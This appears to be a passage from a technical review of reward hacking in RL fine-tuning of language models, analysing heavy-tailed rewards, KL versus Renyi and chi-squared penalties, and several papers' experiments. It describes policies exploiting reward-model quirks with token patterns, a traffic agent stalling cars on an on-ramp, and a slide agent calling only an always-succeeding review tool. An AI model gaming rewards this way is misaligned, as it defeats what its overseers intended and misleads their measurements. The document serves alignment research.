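Even when the complete combination earns 1,000 points of pure error, a policy that makes the 20 choices independently has to move far from its starting point to produce it. Each choice must go the favoured way with probability 0.71 before the combination appears once in 1,000 answers, and the KL divergence is then 5.1 nats. The theorem's policy produces the combination equally often at 0.013 nats, because it makes all 20 choices the favoured way in that one answer and leaves the other 999 alone. To reach that policy, training would have to link the choices without making each one more common by itself, but partial credit for partial combinations pushes it towards making each one more common.

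A strong KL penalty could in principle undo the separate shifts after the climb and keep the link. None of the experiments above tested this.

The KL divergence is large where the experiments allow an estimate. The rise of "Tuesday" from 0.16% to 47.7% of stories implies at least 2.4 nats, not counting the other words that changed. The word contributed only about 0.01 nats when it reached 1%, so the run passed through a low-KL stage but did not stay there. "Silver" went from almost never appearing to about half of all answers in roughly 20 steps. In the programming runs that reached onset, hacks made up at least half of the answers, far more than one in 1,000.

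The goblins are a partial exception. OpenAI reports that use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after one release. If one answer in 10,000 had contained the word before, that rise would correspond to a KL divergence of about 0.0001 nats. A reward can therefore noticeably change how often a rare feature appears with very little KL divergence, but the gain in reward is also small unless the feature scores extremely high. The harm in this case was an odd word choice.

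The objection is weaker for a smooth heavy tail, because training can reach a rare hack by climbing gradually. If errors follow the t⁻³ distribution, a million answers from the base policy contain about 125 with an error above 20. If answers with larger errors resemble these, each update raises their probability too, and the policy can move up the tail without sampling anything that is extremely rare at the time. By the time 1% of answers had errors of about 1,000, the expected reward would have risen by 10 points at a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. An algorithm that preserves the size of the reward, such as Dr.GRPO, would then push that 1% higher, which would increase the KL divergence. This route exists only if answers with errors of 1,000 resemble those with errors of 20, which depends on the reward model.

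## What happened when models were trained on heavy-tailed rewards?

Ordinary reward models offer little chance to observe training on heavy-tailed rewards, because the two that Kwa and colleagues measured had light tails. Zhang and colleagues therefore created a heavy tail artificially by stretching the scores of an ordinary reward model, then trained a small language model on the stretched scores.

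### Stretching an ordinary reward

The base policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they had first fine-tuned on dialogues. The proxy reward came from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on a public set of human preference comparisons. They shifted and rescaled its scores, using statistics from the base policy's answers to 256 prompts, and then transformed each score r into

U = sign(r) · |r|^κ, with κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10.

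At κ = 1 the reward is unchanged. Training used GRPO with four answers per prompt and β = 1, for up to 1,500 steps. Every 10 steps, a stronger reward model with 1.7 billion parameters scored the policy's answers to 128 other prompts. This score, which the paper calls the gold reward, had no influence on training and stands in for V.

The transform shrinks scores below 1 and greatly enlarges scores above 1. The table assumes that the rescaled scores follow a standard normal distribution under the base policy.

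| κ | Reward for r = 0.5 | Reward for r = 2 | Reward for r = 3 | Answers with a reward above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | practically none |
| 6 | 0.02 | 64 | 729 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 256 | 6,561 | 1 in 110 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 1 in 43 |

At κ = 8, a reward of 1,000 is millions of times more common than the spike. The batch settings imply 12,000 to 48,000 sampled answers per run, depending on whether the batch size of 8 counts answers or prompts. If the policy stayed at π0, about 100 to 400 of those answers would earn more than 1,000. These experiments therefore test how an optimizer responds to extreme rewards that appear regularly in its samples, not whether it would find rare ones.

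With a KL penalty and κ above 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the gold reward rose at first and then collapsed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to occasional extreme rewards that dominate the gradient, and to a penalty that hardly increases when only a small share of answers changes. In their explanation, the policy learns to exploit quirks of the proxy while staying relatively close to the base policy in KL divergence. That would match the theorem, but the experiment's design doesn't rule out other explanations.

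### What the transform changes besides the tail

The transform preserves the ranking of answers, so best-of-n sampling would return the same answer for every κ. It also stretches utility and error together. Raising κ from 1 to 10 gives a far larger reward to an answer that the small reward model overrates, but also to a good answer with the same score. In Corollary 1, however, V is light-tailed, so the extreme rewards are almost entirely error.

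The low-KL policies of the theorem exist in this setup. Raising the share of answers that score above 3 from 0.135% to 1% takes only 0.011 nats of KL divergence, and at κ = 8 it increases the expected reward by about 150. But the resulting policy favours the answers that the original reward model ranks highest. Those answers were probably better than average, at least at first, since the gold reward rose early in training. If so, the policy would be slightly better than the base policy.

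Raising κ also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. For normal scores, the standard deviation of the reward is 1 at κ = 1 and about 1,400 at κ = 8, so keeping β at 1 resembles training on the original reward with β = 0.0007. The exact optimum changes even more. At κ = 1 and β = 1, it raises the average score by one standard deviation, with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. At κ = 8, an answer six standard deviations above the mean is about as rare as the spike and has a reward of 1.7 million, so the exact optimum would shift to such answers at any β below about 81,000.

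A run at κ = 1 with a tiny β would separate the effect of the heavy tail from that of the small β. If the gold reward also collapsed in that run, a heavy tail would not be necessary for the collapse. Such a collapse is plausible, since Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with ordinary reward models.

All of this changes if the code standardizes rewards within each group. Zhang and colleagues say only that they form a "group-relative reward signal", which could describe GRPO with or without this step. With standardization, no answer in a group of four can have an advantage above √3 ≈ 1.73.

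| κ | Advantages after standardization |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44, 0.24, −0.36, −1.32 |
| 8 | 1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58 |

The best answer gains little from the transform, but the differences among the other three vanish. If the most extreme score is negative, the three better answers all get the same advantage of 0.58. A collapse under these conditions would come from a coarser training signal, because the optimizer never receives a reward in the thousands.

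The judge is also a model, and it might penalize unfamiliar text that people would accept, or overrate text that both reward models also overrate. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, whose experiments come later in this section, chose not to train a language model directly on their own judge because they found it "could be hacked with enough optimization pressure".

### How large was the KL divergence at the collapse?

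The theorem describes a failure at a KL divergence near zero. Zhang and colleagues plot reward against divergence but don't state in their text the divergence at which the gold reward starts to fall. However, the size of a collapse sets a minimum for the divergence.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* shows that if a reward has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's under the base policy, the gain from optimizing it grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence. By the same reasoning, if gold scores are normal under the base policy with standard deviation s, a policy at KL divergence K can raise or lower their average by at most s · √(2K).

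| Fall in average gold reward below the base policy's | Smallest possible KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 0.005 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.125 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2 |

The theorem's policy in the spike example has a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the base policy, and at that divergence the average judge score could fall by at most 0.16 standard deviations. If the average falls far below the base policy's level, the KL divergence therefore can't be near zero, unless the judge's scores have a heavy lower tail. A rise followed by a collapse looks more like the overoptimization curves that Gao and colleagues measured than like Corollary 1, in which V stays near its starting value.

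### Rényi divergence as a stricter penalty

The main proposal of Zhang and colleagues is to replace KL divergence in the penalty with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α above 1:

D_α(π‖π0) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ π(y) · ( π(y)/π0(y) )^(α−1)

As α approaches 1, D_α becomes the KL divergence. A higher α gives more weight to outputs that have become much more likely, so D_α never falls as α rises. At α = 2, it equals log(1 + χ²), where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π(y)/π0(y) over the new policy's outputs, minus 1.

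In the spike example, the policy that writes the spike once in 1,000 answers has a KL divergence of 0.013 nats but a Rényi divergence of 6.9 nats at α = 2, because the spike has become a million times more likely. A cap of 1 nat on Rényi divergence lets the policy write the spike in only 0.004% of answers, which gives an expected reward of 0.04, whereas the same cap on KL allows it in 6%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that bounding the Rényi divergence also bounds the rise in expected proxy reward, provided the reward's tails fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some θ > 0. This condition covers their stretched rewards but not a power law such as t⁻³. At α = 2, however, finite variance is enough for a similar bound, because the expected reward can rise by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times √χ². These results bound the proxy reward U but guarantee nothing about V.

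In theory, a Rényi penalty with a fixed β protects less than a cap. A policy that always writes the spike has a divergence of 20.7 nats from the base policy at every order, including KL. At β = 40 it therefore scores about 171 on the Rényi objective, while the base policy scores nearly 0. The exact optimum at α = 2 still writes the spike every time.

Training from the base policy would probably not reach the exact optimum of the Rényi-penalized objective, even with exact gradients. At α = 2 and β = 40, the objective rises until the spike's probability reaches about 14 in a billion, then falls, and rises again only when the probability exceeds 8%. Gradient ascent would stop at the first peak. Under a KL penalty with the same β, the objective rises until almost all the probability is on the spike. The Rényi penalty therefore works here because the dip in its objective keeps training from reaching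 the exact optimum.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with every whole-number Rényi order from 2 to 10, again with β = 1. The gold reward typically rose and then levelled off, and it kept rising with the proxy reward over the range the runs covered. They conclude that Rényi regularization gives more reliable control when rewards are heavy-tailed.

The comparison favours the Rényi runs because every run used the same β. For any given policy, the Rényi penalty is at least as large as the KL penalty, so the Rényi runs had a stronger penalty as well as a different one. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented the collapse, perhaps with the same gain in gold reward. The described setup also includes no repeated runs with different random seeds, although KL-penalized runs can vary widely.

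### Added noise and exploitable token patterns

In another test, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the reward. They drew the noise from a Weibull distribution with shape 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, where lower values mean heavier tails, then subtracted the mean and scaled the noise to an estimate of the reward's standard error. With all four shapes, the gold reward again rose and levelled off.

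The paper's main text says that control with KL became unstable under both constructions, but the setup for the noise runs lists only orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, none of which is KL. These runs therefore cannot show that a KL penalty would have done worse. The noise also averages to zero for every answer, so it doesn't change any answer's expected reward. If the code draws fresh noise each time it scores an answer, no policy can exploit it, and the exact optimum is the same as without noise. The noise can still push individual updates in the wrong direction. At shape 0.2 its standard deviation is about 1,900 times its scale, and most draws lie about 120 scale units below zero, with rare, very large values above.

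The paper also measures how heavy the tails of the stretched rewards were, using the average of exp(−0.4 · U). At κ = 8 in a KL run, this average was 3.2 million times larger after the transform than before. It responds to very low rewards and hardly at all to high ones, but catastrophic Goodhart depends on the upper tail. The reported growth rate implies that the lowest reward in the sample was about −48, which was an ordinary score of about −1.6 before the transform.

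In the final experiment, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained with GRPO to exploit weaknesses in a frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters. It learned to produce token patterns that earned abnormally high scores. Training used 5,000 prompts, with eight answers to each, and β = 1. A different reward model scored the text of the answers without the prompts.

Under the KL penalty, the high end of the reward distribution grew heavier. As divergence increased, the exploited reward model's score kept rising, while the judge's score rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores rose together and levelled off, and order 4 suppressed the extreme scores more than order 2 did.

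This experiment matches the theory better in one respect, because the reward model's own errors produced the high scores. But the heavy tail appeared in the outputs of policies that were already learning to exploit the reward model, while the theorems concern the tail under the base policy. The experiment shows that training can produce extreme rewards from an unaltered reward model, under conditions designed to expose its weaknesses. It also has the problem of a fixed β, and the paper again does not report the KL divergence at which the judge's score began to fall.

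### When the penalty weight is tuned

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) varied the weight of each penalty, a comparison that these experiments lack. It defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking as optimization that leaves the true reward below the base policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

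They prove a lower bound on true utility for any policy whose behaviour the base policy could also have produced. Let ρ be the correlation between U and V under the base policy, and measure the gain in each in base standard deviations. Then

gain in V ≥ (1/ρ) · ( gain in U − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ).

For the theorem's low-KL policy in the spike example, raising expected reward by 1 is a gain of 31.6 standard deviations, because the reward's standard deviation under the base policy is only 0.032. The square root of χ² is also 31.6, so the bound's two terms nearly cancel when the correlation is low. The large proxy gain is then almost no evidence of real improvement, which is correct for the spike. The bound requires only finite variances, not light tails.

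In their RLHF test, Laidlaw and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter Pythia model as the proxy reward and used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model as the true reward. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy with PPO and added the penalty to the loss as a separate term. If an answer becomes a million times more likely, its KL term is about 14 and its chi-squared term is about one million, before weighting. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds. The base policy scored 16.37.

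| Penalty weight | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 8.80 | 9.20 |
| 0.00025 | 9.48 | 14.05 |
| 0.0008 | 8.84 | 16.94 |
| 0.0025 | 14.22 | 16.84 |
| 0.008 | 12.73 | 16.71 |
| 0.025 | 16.81 | 16.59 |
| 0.08 | 16.52 | 16.43 |
| 0.25 | 16.33 | 16.22 |
| 0.8 | 16.25 | 16.13 |

Without any penalty, the median was 9.16, so an ordinary learned reward produced a severe collapse even though no one had deliberately made its tail heavier. Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure the tails of this proxy. It may have had a naturally heavy tail, but the results do not require one.

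A well-tuned KL penalty did almost as well as the best chi-squared penalty, and the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation across seeds, 0.27. The chi-squared penalty was much easier to tune. It beat the base policy at every weight from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. The same difference could explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, if β = 1 is within the range that works for Rényi penalties but outside the range that works for KL.

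Training with the best KL weight was also less reliable than training with chi-squared. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained policies' answers with the base policy's, the median win rate was 51.5% with KL and 52.8% with chi-squared. But one of the five KL runs won 11.9% of comparisons, while the chi-squared runs all won between 52.0% and 54.0%.

That failed run cannot be the low-KL failure the theorem describes. A policy identical to the base policy would win half of the comparisons. Because processing outputs cannot increase KL divergence, a win rate of 11.9% requires a divergence of at least 0.33 nats from the base policy. That is 25 times the divergence of the theorem's policy in the spike example, and the actual value could be much higher.

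### Failures without an extreme reward

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies in four simulated environments with flawed rewards. In the traffic simulator, the proxy reward was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. The policy learned to stop a car on the on-ramp, which kept the motorway moving quickly while the cars behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.

In tasks with many steps, a small change in each action can lead to very different situations. The experiments therefore compared the usual penalty on changes in the policy's actions with a penalty on changes in how often it reaches each situation (its occupancy measure). The table gives the median true reward for each method at its best penalty weight, where higher is better.

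| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

A KL penalty on actions barely improved on the base policy in the pandemic simulator and made insulin dosing slightly worse. KL on occupancy did better in both, and in the pandemic simulator its best result, −10.24, beat chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two kinds of KL penalty are equivalent for a language model that writes one answer to one prompt, so most of the advantage of occupancy penalties would not carry over to standard RLHF. That advantage could matter for agents that act over many steps in an unpredictable environment. Kwa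 and colleagues note that their result also applies to KL on occupancy, because KL's weakness with heavy tails does not depend on which distribution the penalty covers.

A policy can also collapse when rewards are tiny. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes a 1,000-step GRPO run that trained an agent to make slide presentations. Tools that produced slides could fail and incur a negative reward, while a tool for reviewing the presentation always reported success. The agent ended up calling almost nothing but the review tool. Average reward rose from about −1 towards 0, even though the agent was no longer making slides. The paper attributes the collapse to several factors, including the lack of a KL penalty and a bonus of 0.01 for each successful step.
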